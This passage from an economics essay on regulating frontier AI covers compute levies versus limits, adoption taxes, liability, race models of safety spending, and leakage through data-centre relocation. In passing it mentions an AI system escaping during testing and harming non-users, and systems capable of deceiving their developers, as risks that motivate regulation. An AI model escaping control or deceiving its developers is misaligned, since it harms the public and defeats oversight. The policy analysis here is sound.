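| 0 | +$3m | +$12m |
| –1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| –6 | –$9m | –$36m |

Uncertainty about costs therefore favours a price only when harm rises gently. In the first row, for example, the price spares developers very expensive cuts that would bring only ordinary benefits. When harm rises steeply, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for a limit. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that, on the cost side of the formula, a limit is better when marginal costs are relatively flat, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in the quantity.

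Whether a price or a limit is better for frontier AI depends on what the rule applies to. Expected harm is proportional to the probability of a disaster, so reducing that probability from three in 10,000 to two prevents as much expected harm as reducing it from two to one. B″ would therefore be near zero for a levy on probability, which favours a price. But harm may rise very steeply with compute or capability. For example, a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon is much more dangerous than one that almost can. If governments can observe only compute, the case for a limit is stronger, provided they know roughly where the danger starts to rise steeply.

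This simple version of the formula also assumes that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about benefits. With AI, the systems that are hardest to make safe may well be the most dangerous. Suppose B″ is again zero, but a unit of risk reduction is worth $15 million when costs are high and $9 million when they are low. Removing 8 units is then the best choice in both cases, but the levy removes only 6 when costs are high, which is when each unit is worth most. The limit now has a $3 million advantage over the levy, instead of the levy having a $3 million advantage over the limit.

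### One tax for many uses

Much of the harm from AI depends on who uses a model and for what. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Companies move too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and a tax on using the technology can slow them down. The right tax in sector *i* is:

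τᵢ = μληᵢ(δᵢ − γᵢ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and ηᵢ is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The damage to society is δᵢ and the part that companies bear is γᵢ, both per unit of the technology's quality, Q. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the technology's growth rate g turns a growing stream of future damage into a present value.

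Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical illustration uses a 20% chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years, a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back, a 4% discount rate and, in the slower case, 2.6% growth. If a disaster would cost society 2.25 times a sector's output, with companies bearing 1.5 times output, the formula gives a starting tax of about 27% of that sector's output. If it would cost society four times a sector's output, with companies bearing twice output, the starting tax is about 71%.

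A single tax can still produce the right result in some cases, even though the ideal rates differ so much, because at any given time it only has to hold back the sectors that shouldn't yet adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this works if the sectors that are most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the companies in them. Otherwise, the tax delays every sector without changing the order in which they adopt. Their example is disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy while making money for the platforms. They suggest a regulatory sandbox, which bars the most harmful sectors from adopting until a set date and leaves the others free. In their model, some version of the sandbox is always better than no regulation, and combining it with a uniform tax is better than either alone.

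A levy on frontier training is a uniform tax in this sense, because the developer pays it before anyone knows who will use the model. Even at the right average rate, the levy would probably need to be combined with limits on particular uses.

The right rate also changes over time. With the figures above, the tax in every sector initially falls by about 1.4% a year, as society becomes more confident that no disaster is coming. With 3.8% growth it falls by only 0.2% a year, because the possible damage grows almost as fast as confidence does. If the technology grew faster than λ, the tax would never fall to zero. A rate fixed by treaty for decades would therefore move further from the right level.

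Faster growth can even justify slower adoption. Full adoption takes about 40 years at 2.6% growth and almost 60 at 3.8%, because a more capable technology does more damage and a short delay sacrifices little when the distant gains are so large. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however widely it uses the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by Joshua Gans in which adoption reveals the harm, so faster adoption can be right if it is reversible.

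### Developers who doubt the risk or can't pay for it

A corrective tax may fail even if set at the right level on average. In the earlier example, a training run makes a $2 billion profit, and safeguards costing $0.5 billion cut the expected harm from $3 billion to $0.3 billion. Suppose governments make the developer pay only for disasters that occur, and the developer thinks the official risk estimates are ten times too high. It expects to pay $0.3 billion without safeguards and $0.03 billion with them, so it leaves them out and expects to keep $1.7 billion instead of $1.47 billion.

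Guerreiro and colleagues find the same problem in a model where a developer decides how widely to release an AI system. Payment after the fact works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic. A levy in advance does better because the developer has to pay it regardless of its view of the risk.

The model has an earlier stage, though, when the developer can test the system on a limited number of users. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the test more and wants to include too many people. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on what the developer believes, which the regulator can't observe. Developers would also have a reason to exaggerate their pessimism to pay less. With a single rate per user, the regulator can only set the tax to suit the average developer.

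The remedy in the model is to limit the size of the test, then approve or block wider release based on the results. This achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes, because even the most pessimistic developer wants a test at least as large as the limit allows. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could do the same if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the efficient choice, but such a tax is in effect a limit. They see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of the limited testing their model predicts.

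Limited liability further weakens payment after the fact. The disaster in the training example would cost $30 trillion. If the developer has only $100 billion to lose, a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster gives it an expected bill of $10 million. Safeguards that reduce the chance by 90% would cost it $500 million but save it only $9 million. When Guerreiro and colleagues cap each period's tax at that period's sales revenue, payment after the fact fails for both the initial test and the later release, even if everyone agrees about the risk. A tax in advance still works for the release but not for the test, while testing combined with approval works for both.

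Under some proposals, the developer would have to set the money aside beforehand. *AI Cap-and-Trade* mentions a deposit that governments would return with interest if a model caused no safety problems for a set period, and Guerreiro and colleagues mention mandatory insurance. A deposit makes smaller claims easier to collect, but no company could deposit $30 trillion. Insurance may be hard to buy because major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

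The case for approval depends on whose beliefs are right. Guerreiro and colleagues, whose paper is a preprint, judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so they assume in their model that an optimistic developer is mistaken. They accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree and courts can enforce claims. Internationally, governments would also have to agree with one another. If the US government thought a model was ten times less dangerous than the Chinese government did, one could approve it and the other block it under the same written standard.

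The model also assumes that a small test does little damage because harm grows with the number of users. But an AI system that escapes during testing can harm people who never used it. To prevent that, regulators would have to approve a system before it is tested, and sometimes before it is trained, when they have the least evidence.

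## How a levy changes safety spending when developers race

In the examples so far, each developer weighed the levy against the cost of its own safeguards and ignored its rivals. In a race, a developer that spends more on safety has less to spend on winning, and a levy also changes what every rival can afford. A charge on compute can make all the developers less safe, even if every country applies it at the same rate and developers can choose their own methods.

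### Buying performance and buying safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team expects that AI to be extremely powerful, so each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. But each team's capability is set from the start, so the model can't show what happens when compute becomes more expensive.

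*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, lets developers buy their capability. Each one buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). A levy on compute raises r. The two uses produce:

p = B·Xₚ^β

s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

p is performance and s is safety, measured as the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. If s is 9, the developer avoids disaster nine times in ten. A and B describe how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β describe the return on extra compute. If α is 0.5, quadrupling safety compute doubles s.

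The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety for the same safety compute. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect those odds. The exponent could be negative where the market rewards only safe products, and the paper gives self-driving cars as a possible example.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, there is no prize and every developer pays a cost d. Each developer therefore expects:

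u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

σ is the probability that no developer causes a disaster. In the basic version, it is the product of each developer's probability of avoiding one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. The developers choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

### When dearer compute lowers safety

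The paper's first claim is that, when identical developers face one price, raising that price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety shows why. The odds of safety are then proportional to Xₛ^α·Xₚ^(−θβ), so multiplying both inputs by c multiplies the odds by c^(α−θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds by 2^(0.5−0.5θ), which is about 0.84 if θ is 1.5 and 1.19 if θ is 0.5. A levy reduces inputs because developers buy less compute. Halving both inputs improves the odds by 19% if θ is 1.5 and worsens them by 16% if θ is 0.5. In the second case, the weaker systems are easier to make safe, but not by enough to make up for the lost safety work.

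Developers don't have to cut both uses equally, so the full equilibrium is a little different. Suppose two identical developers would each lose half the value of the prize in a disaster. Each starts with nine-to-one odds of not causing one, so the combined risk is 19%. Solving the model for a levy that doubles the price of compute gives the following results.

| Levy | Disaster risk if θ = 0.5 | Disaster risk if θ = 1.5 |
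|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Doubles the price of all compute | 21.0% | 17.9% |
| Doubles the price of performance compute only | 17.2% | 15.6% |

When θ is 0.5, the levy on all compute leads developers to cut performance compute by 53% and safety compute by 46%. They shift their budgets towards safety, but the risk still rises because the levy falls on compute, which developers need for safety as well as for performance. This happens even though all three conditions for a uniform rule hold in this example.

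The effects are also small. Even doubling the price of compute raises or lowers the risk by only one or two percentage points. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen writes that changing prices alone doesn't look like an especially promising way to improve safety.

A levy on risk itself would avoid the first problem. In the model, it would act like a higher d, since each developer would lose more from a disaster. For both values of θ in the table, developers then spend more on safety and less on performance, so the risk falls. If θ is close to zero, they may spend slightly more on performance too, because the prize is more likely to survive.

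### Exempting safety work

If governments can't measure risk well enough to charge for it, they could charge for compute but exempt compute used for safety. The last row of the table shows that risk then falls in both cases. For identical developers, it falls whenever θ is positive. Safety compute still shrinks by about 8% when θ is 0.5, even though it is exempt, because less capable systems need less of it.

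But the same chip can be used for safety or capabilities work, so a developer that pays no levy on safety compute will want to label as much of its training as possible as safety training. Some training does serve both purposes. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions can make it safer and more useful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* describes this dual use of compute as a moral hazard that remains even if the body setting prices knows everything about the developers.

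Jensen's summary suggests a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. This would reward safety itself, so developers would gain nothing by relabelling their training. Christoph's permits would also reward safety, because they cost less for a run with stronger safeguards. Both depend on good audits. If an audit measures the wrong thing, developers will spend their safety budgets on passing it.

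### What would reveal θ

The paper doesn't estimate θ, so it doesn't show which column of the table is closer to reality. It has good evidence that performance follows a power law in compute, but less evidence that safety does, drawn from a few benchmarks. It also cites Bai and colleagues, who found in 2022 that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models scaled similarly with model size. That finding is at most weak evidence for a low θ, because a chatbot's polite refusals are a poor guide to how hard it would be to control a system capable of deceiving its developers.

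An experiment could estimate whether a uniform levy on compute would make identical developers safer, without measuring θ on its own. A developer would train models of several sizes and give each size several amounts of safety training. Suppose quadrupling safety compute doubles the odds that a model passes a demanding safety test. The levy would make identical developers less safe if quadrupling performance compute, with safety compute held fixed, cuts those odds by less than half, and safer if it cuts them by more than half.

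Comparing models already on the market would be less informative, because safety methods improve between generations. Any test also measures failures milder than the disaster the levy is meant to prevent. And θ may change, from low while people can still check a model's work to much higher once they can't, in which case a result from today's models would mislead governments about future ones.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model has other limits. The prize is the same however capable the winning system is, developers choose only once, and they can't enter or leave the race. A heavy levy might drive some developers out, which could change safety more than anything the others do with their budgets. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can cause premature deployment, but also too little entry, because firms may wait to learn from their rivals'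 experiments.

The researchers tested the four claims numerically rather than proving them as theorems. They computed each developer's best response to the others, repeated this until the choices stopped changing, and checked whether each claim held across a range of parameter values. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior". The first claim has stronger support than the rest because the scaling argument supports it directly.

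### Different prices for different developers

The other three claims cover cases where developers face different prices. The paper discusses these cases in terms of subsidies, but charging one developer a lower levy rate has the same effect as subsidizing it.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as desired, provided developers lose something in a disaster. Rivals can then barely compete, so the subsidised developer can spend its cheap compute on safety instead of performance. Unless θ is low, though, the first part of the subsidy raises the risk, because the developer buys more performance while its rival is still close enough to compete. The result also depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that valued performance for its own sake would keep improving it.

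An international regime could hardly use this result, since governments would have to agree on whose company should win. The result is still a reason to avoid moderate discounts, which a treaty would be more likely to contain.

The third claim concerns which developer should get a moderate subsidy if one is better at producing performance. In the paper's example, one developer is twice as productive and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because both are willing to pay for safety and helping the leader would push the laggard to skimp on it. When θ is high, neither wants to spend much on safety, so it is better to help the stronger developer, which widens its lead and reduces the competitive pressure on it. At the highest values of θ in the example, it is best to give no subsidy. If only the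 winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1.

If advanced systems are much harder to make safe, a lower levy rate for developers that are catching up would narrow the gap between rivals and increase the risk. The countries hosting those developers would probably ask for the lower rate, and it might look fair.

The last claim is about subsidising the more careful developer. Suppose one developer thinks safety is expensive and the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, it is safer to subsidise the one that expects safety to be expensive when their beliefs are far enough apart, but it can be safer to subsidise the other when the difference is moderate. The claim fails if either developer can cause a disaster. The results are no clearer when the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more from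 a disaster. If it gets the subsidy, its careless rival cuts corners to keep up. The careful developer sacrifices less safety when its rival is subsidised, so subsidising the rival may lead to a lower total risk.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced for at least five rounds, and unsafe choices increased their own risk of a setback. The researchers conclude that a taste for risk alone doesn't explain unsafe play. Early choices, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind also mattered. But participants risked only their own progress, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone.

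### Penalties, rewards and over-regulation

A regime could penalise unsafe development or reward safe development instead of changing the price of compute. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares the two in a race where developers tend to copy whoever is doing best. Developing safely costs money and takes longer, but developing unsafely may lead to a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained.

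Suppose skipping safety precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. If both developers skip them, they reach the prize sooner, which is worth the risk to them if the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads whenever the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up unsafe even though they would be better off if all of them were safe.

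Han and colleagues added developers that act safely and try to influence the others, which somewhat slows their own progress. Some slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. Others help safe rivals go faster by sharing knowledge or staff. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* describes these incentives as government taxes and subsidies, but in the model rival developers impose them and lose speed by doing so.

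Penalties reduced unsafe behaviour over a wider range of conditions than rewards did, even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. But very efficient penalties also suppressed unsafe development when the risk was below 33%. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, because the developers as a group would have gained from going faster. Rewards never caused over-regulation, but they worked better than penalties only when they slowed the giver substantially and sped up the recipient by much more. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the risk is unclear and penalties once it is known to be high.

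This advice doesn't transfer easily to catastrophic risk. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the 33% threshold leaves out harm to everyone else. If we include harm to the public, society should accept far less risk, and much of what the model treats as over-regulation would be justified. The advice makes more sense for ordinary AI products whose failures mainly hurt their makers.

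In a later paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) let developers choose whether to make a binding promise to act safely. Only those that break a promise face sanctions. In their model of a short race, this leads to good outcomes for society at every level of risk, so a rule that applies to everyone isn't always necessary. This model, too, leaves out harm to people outside the race.

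Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, replace the rivals with private regulators that slow down any unsafe company they catch. Over-regulation returns when the risk is low and cutting corners saves a lot of time. They also find that governments shouldn't pay regulators only for catching offenders, because if companies behave well whenever inspection is good, a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour works better.

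### Charging for harm when there is a prize to win

Even a levy equal to the harm a developer does to its rivals may be too low in a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three, and arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

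In the main scenario, each lab puts half its compute into capability research, and takeoff lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set that share at the level best for the three labs together, takeoff would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as illustrations, not estimates.

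The labs race because each counts only a third of the risk it creates and each hopes to take the prize from the others. Gan calculates what happens if every lab has to count the whole risk from its own research, as it would under a levy equal to the expected harm to the other two. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, which is still far above the 6% under the common rule because the labs keep competing for the prize. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to about 8%, compared with 4% under the common rule. A real levy could also cover harm to the public, which Gan leaves out, and would then slow the labs further.

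A uniform safety standard has a similar problem, because making each step safer can also make developers willing to take the steps faster. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs also faced a common limit on research. The model probably overstates how much labs would speed up, since they take the extra compute from customer services, which earn them nothing in the model.

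The number of developers also affects how they divide their compute. Gan finds that two labs would spend 11% of their compute on capability research, while four would spend 95%, the maximum. This assumes that adding a lab doesn't itself increase the total risk at a given pace. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that dividing the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

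Their model also gives a result similar to the first claim about compute prices. Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but its effect on the chance of disaster once AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. That effect reverses at a critical number, above which firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. A levy that reduced every firm's resources could therefore make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

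Developers may sometimes hold back without a levy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. If exceeding the safe level carries little risk, the firms race. If the risk is high, racing can't last, because each firm would rather slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

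Under a constant hazard, two evenly matched firms both gain by pacing themselves instead of racing forever if the yearly risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β (unrelated to the exponents above) is the rate at which profits grow when both race. If g is 0.5 and profits grow by 4% a year, the threshold is 2%. A levy that took half of that growth would lower the threshold to 1%. The levy would not change the speed of safety progress, because the model takes that speed as given. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another recent race model, does the same.

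Whether it is safer for developers to know more about one another depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, more information increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The difference may come from timing, since the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and can't slow down when a rival does.

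The earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster detection can also do harm when firms only partly trust each other, because each may wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. This incentive to wait disappears once detection is fast enough.

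## How much risk remains when some developers stay outside

The race models in the last section mostly put every developer under the same rule. When some stay outside, the effect of the rule depends on how separate risks combine. Suppose developer *i* has a chance pᵢ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

total risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

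Each developer avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − pᵢ. The symbol Π means multiplying these probabilities together, which gives the chance that every developer avoids one.

In an invented example, ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the total risk is 18.3%. A safety rule cuts the risk from each developer that follows it to 0.2%.

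| Developers following the rule | Developers outside | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ten at 2% | 18.3% |
| Ten at 0.2% | None | 2.0% |
| Nine at 0.2% | One at 2% | 3.7% |
| Five at 0.2% | Five at 2% | 10.5% |
| Nine at 0.2% | One at 10% | 11.6% |
| Nine at 0.2% | One at 16.8% | 18.3% |

If a single developer stays outside and carries on as before, the rule loses only about a tenth of its benefit. But if that developer becomes about 16.8% more dangerous, the entire benefit is lost.

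Even at 2%, the developer outside the rule accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, and, as in the earlier example with two developers, the participants can't offset that risk by being more careful. If these yearly risks lasted for ten years, the chance of a catastrophe would be 87% without the rule, 18% if every developer followed it, and 32% if one stayed outside.

The break-even point of 16.8% depends on the number of developers and on how much the rule reduces risk. With three developers instead of ten, one of them outside, the gain disappears once the outsider's risk reaches 5.5%. With ten developers and a weaker rule that only halves each participant's risk, it disappears at 10.6%. The smaller group may be more realistic. If cost trends continue, only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an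 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

A rise in the outsider's risk counts against the rule only if the rule caused it. If the outsider's risk would have reached 10% anyway, the total risk without the rule would have been 25%, so the rule has cut the total by more than half.

The formula also assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose all ten developers use the same training method, and there is a 2% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would cause a catastrophe at any developer without safeguards. The total risk without a rule is then 2% instead of 18.3%, because the flaw affects either every developer or none. If all ten adopt safeguards, the total risk might fall to 0.2%. But if one developer leaves them out, it stays at 2%, even though the other nine have safeguards.

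### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists call safety from catastrophe a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished public goods by how individual contributions combine. The amount society gets may be the sum of the contributions, the smallest of them (the weakest link) or the largest (the best shot). The economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, as described in Anomaly's (2009) review of the same name, arranges international problems along a similar spectrum, from those that need every country to those that need only one.

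Climate harm depends on total emissions, and Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their cooperation to matter. The risks of independent accidents in frontier training add up in roughly the same way. When each risk is small, the total is close to their sum, so ten risks of 0.2% make about 2%. For this kind of harm, a rule has to cover most of the risk, which may require very few countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) likewise argues that the search for broad cooperation mustn't dilute the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more leverage than anyone else.

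Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and, as Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* recounts, the disease would have survived if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby. Deliberate misuse of AI is closer to this case. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards, so nine careful developers offer little protection if a tenth is careless. The same is true of theft when the models are equally capable, as in the earlier example of two developers with unequal security. For these risks, the rule has to cover every developer whose model is capable enough to be dangerous, but it doesn't need to cover the others.

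For some goods, a single success is enough. Barrett's example is deflecting an asteroid, and an AI equivalent would be discovering a reliable way to control very capable systems. If one laboratory found and published such a method, every other laboratory could use it. Having every developer participate would do little to help find the method, but it would reduce risk only where developers adopted it, so the rule would still have to apply to them.

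It isn't certain that anyone would pay for the best shot. Resources confidently predicts that a single country would deflect the asteroid alone to save itself. Anomaly thinks such goods tend to be undersupplied because leaders would rather leave another country to pay if it can afford to. Hirshleifer's theory supports Anomaly's worry. It predicts that the shortfall is worst for best-shot goods and much milder for weakest-link goods, where one contributor's effort can't replace another's. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this pattern in laboratory experiments where participants contributed in turn.

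The weakest-link result is less comforting when the parties care about safety to different degrees. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three cases to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people. When reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, the person who gains most relative to the cost of effort sets the level, and the others free-ride. When it depends on the lowest effort, the person who gains least relative to that cost sets the level.

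Suppose most developers, acting in their own interest, would improve security until the yearly chance of a theft was 1%, but one would stop at 5%. If the thief can choose any of them, the careful developers have no reason to get below 5% either, because their extra spending would protect nobody. A new developer that would stop at 10% lowers everyone's standard again. In Varian's model, adding people with varied costs makes a system less reliable if it depends on the weakest link, and more reliable if it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. A developer that stays outside an AI rule can therefore do damage that the table leaves out, by making the participants' own safeguards look pointless to them.

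Varian's analysis also affects the choice between a levy and a standard. When safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, making the party that can reduce risk most cheaply pay for the others' losses is enough. When safety depends on the weakest effort, full compensation fails because a party that expects it has no reason to take care itself. Varian finds that the law then needs a standard of due care, with no liability for those who meet it. A levy paid to governments wouldn't compensate rivals, so this argument doesn't rule one out. But Varian adds that many shared levels of effort can be stable in the weakest-link case, and that a legal standard helps everyone settle on the best one, whereas a levy alone gives them no such target.

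### The leakage rate

The table holds the outsider's risk fixed, but the rule may raise it. The leakage rate is the increase in harm that a rule causes outside its coverage, divided by the reduction it causes inside. Analysts measure both in tonnes for carbon, but they would have to use probabilities for frontier AI.

In the example, the joint risk from the nine participants falls from 16.6% to 1.8%, a reduction of 14.8 percentage points. If the rule raises the outsider's risk from 2% to 10%, the leakage rate is that 8-point increase divided by the 14.8-point reduction, or 54%. If the outsider's risk rises to 16.8%, the leakage rate is 100% and the rule has not reduced overall risk.

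Leakage can happen in several ways. A participant may move its training out of reach of the rule. If one of the nine did so and went back to a risk of 2%, the total would rise from 3.7% to 5.5%. Rivals already outside may grow faster by winning customers, researchers or investment from the participants. Or the weights of a participant's model may spread, so that outsiders gain its abilities without training it.

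### How easily training moves

Developers have warned governments about relocation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight, and similar claims that researchers and investors will follow. Companies that would pay for the rule have an interest in making this argument, but people without that interest share the concern. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sees a risk that developers will move to the countries with the weakest safety standards, and hopes that government AI safety institutes can reduce that risk by agreeing on what a reasonable standard is.

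Faivre and Cen expect taxes on data centres to push computing towards lower-tax states and countries unless governments coordinate. They also warn that even a small tax change could tip a firm's decision to relocate. A tax on the use of AI services would be harder to escape, since customers don't move as easily as servers, but a tax on each query would not cover training.

The best evidence on how much a levy would matter comes from a financial model of data centres in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). They estimate the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries, counting 12 years of operation and its remaining value at the end. In the United States, it would be worth roughly $10 billion. They then change one condition at a time.

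| Change for a US data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877m |
| Opening a year late | $543m |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441m |
| No state tax incentives | $338m |
| Opening three months late | $178m |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172m |

Delay is expensive because a working site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at first. It also makes developers wait longer for the computing power to train better models. Most of the construction budget goes on chips and other equipment that cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. Countries differ most in how fast a company can build and connect to power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes about 22 months to get from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in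 Germany.

On these figures, a levy that cost a US site less than about $540 million over its life would be cheaper than moving to a country where an otherwise identical site would open a year later. That suggests a modest levy wouldn't drive much training to countries that build slowly, such as Germany. It might drive some to the Emirates, where the site would already be worth 3.5% more than in the United States. Leakage therefore depends heavily on which countries stay outside, and most of all on whether the fast builders do.

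The finding that time matters more than tax does not always hold, though. India offers data centres a 20-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could save an eligible site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as opening a year earlier. A safety levy could easily be larger. The hypothetical compute levy in the first section came to $1 billion for a single training run, well above the cost of a year's delay at the modelled site.

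A standard could also cause leakage if inspections are slow. A three-month delay costs the modelled site slightly more than moderate tariffs do, but that site earns nothing until it opens. If a regulator took three months to approve one training run, the owner could use the chips for other work in the meantime, so the loss would probably be smaller.

The model also has some gaps. China isn't among the ten countries, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say a 100-megawatt site is no longer large enough for frontier training. They rely mainly on public data and trust the trends more than any single figure. They ask where to build a new site, but a developer trying to avoid a levy could rent existing computing power abroad and move within weeks, if enough were available.

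Moving computers outside the regime has risks that a simple comparison of costs leaves out. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war would push the Emirates from first place to sixth, with a site there worth 7.8% less than one in the United States. A developer that moves its computers but keeps its headquarters and most of its customers inside the regime could also still be subject to a rule that applies to the developer rather than the data centre.

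### Rivals outside and their access to chips

Some outsiders have their own developers, so they don't need to attract training from elsewhere. Their growth depends largely on chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2025 about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and 14% in China, with less than 5% of high-performance AI computing in the European Union. They estimate that China produced 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and expect 1–2% in 2026. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, so its main constraint is chips.

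A regime without China could still cover most of the world's frontier training, but one without the United States would miss most of it, however many other countries joined.

A country's share of chips is only a rough guide to the danger it poses. A government with 14% of the world's clusters could use many of them for one very large training run. Its share could also grow if a levy led participants to buy fewer chips, because manufacturers would have more to sell to outsiders, much as lower demand for oil in one group of countries makes it cheaper elsewhere. Export controls could limit this, but the levy alone wouldn't.

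How long a partial rule works also depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Suppose outside developers are eight months behind, and the rule slows the participants to three-quarters of the outsiders' speed. The gap shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and closes after 32 months. If the rule halves the participants' speed, the gap closes after 16 months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if outsiders make progress by themselves. Outsiders that mainly copy the leaders would slow down too, so the gap would last longer.

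If outside developers lag behind participants, the lag protects people only until the outsiders reach a dangerous level of capability. If participants' models become dangerous in March and outsiders are eight months behind, participants have until November to prepare defences. Misuse risk depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards, so this delay may be most of the protection a partial rule can offer.

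### Spread of model weights

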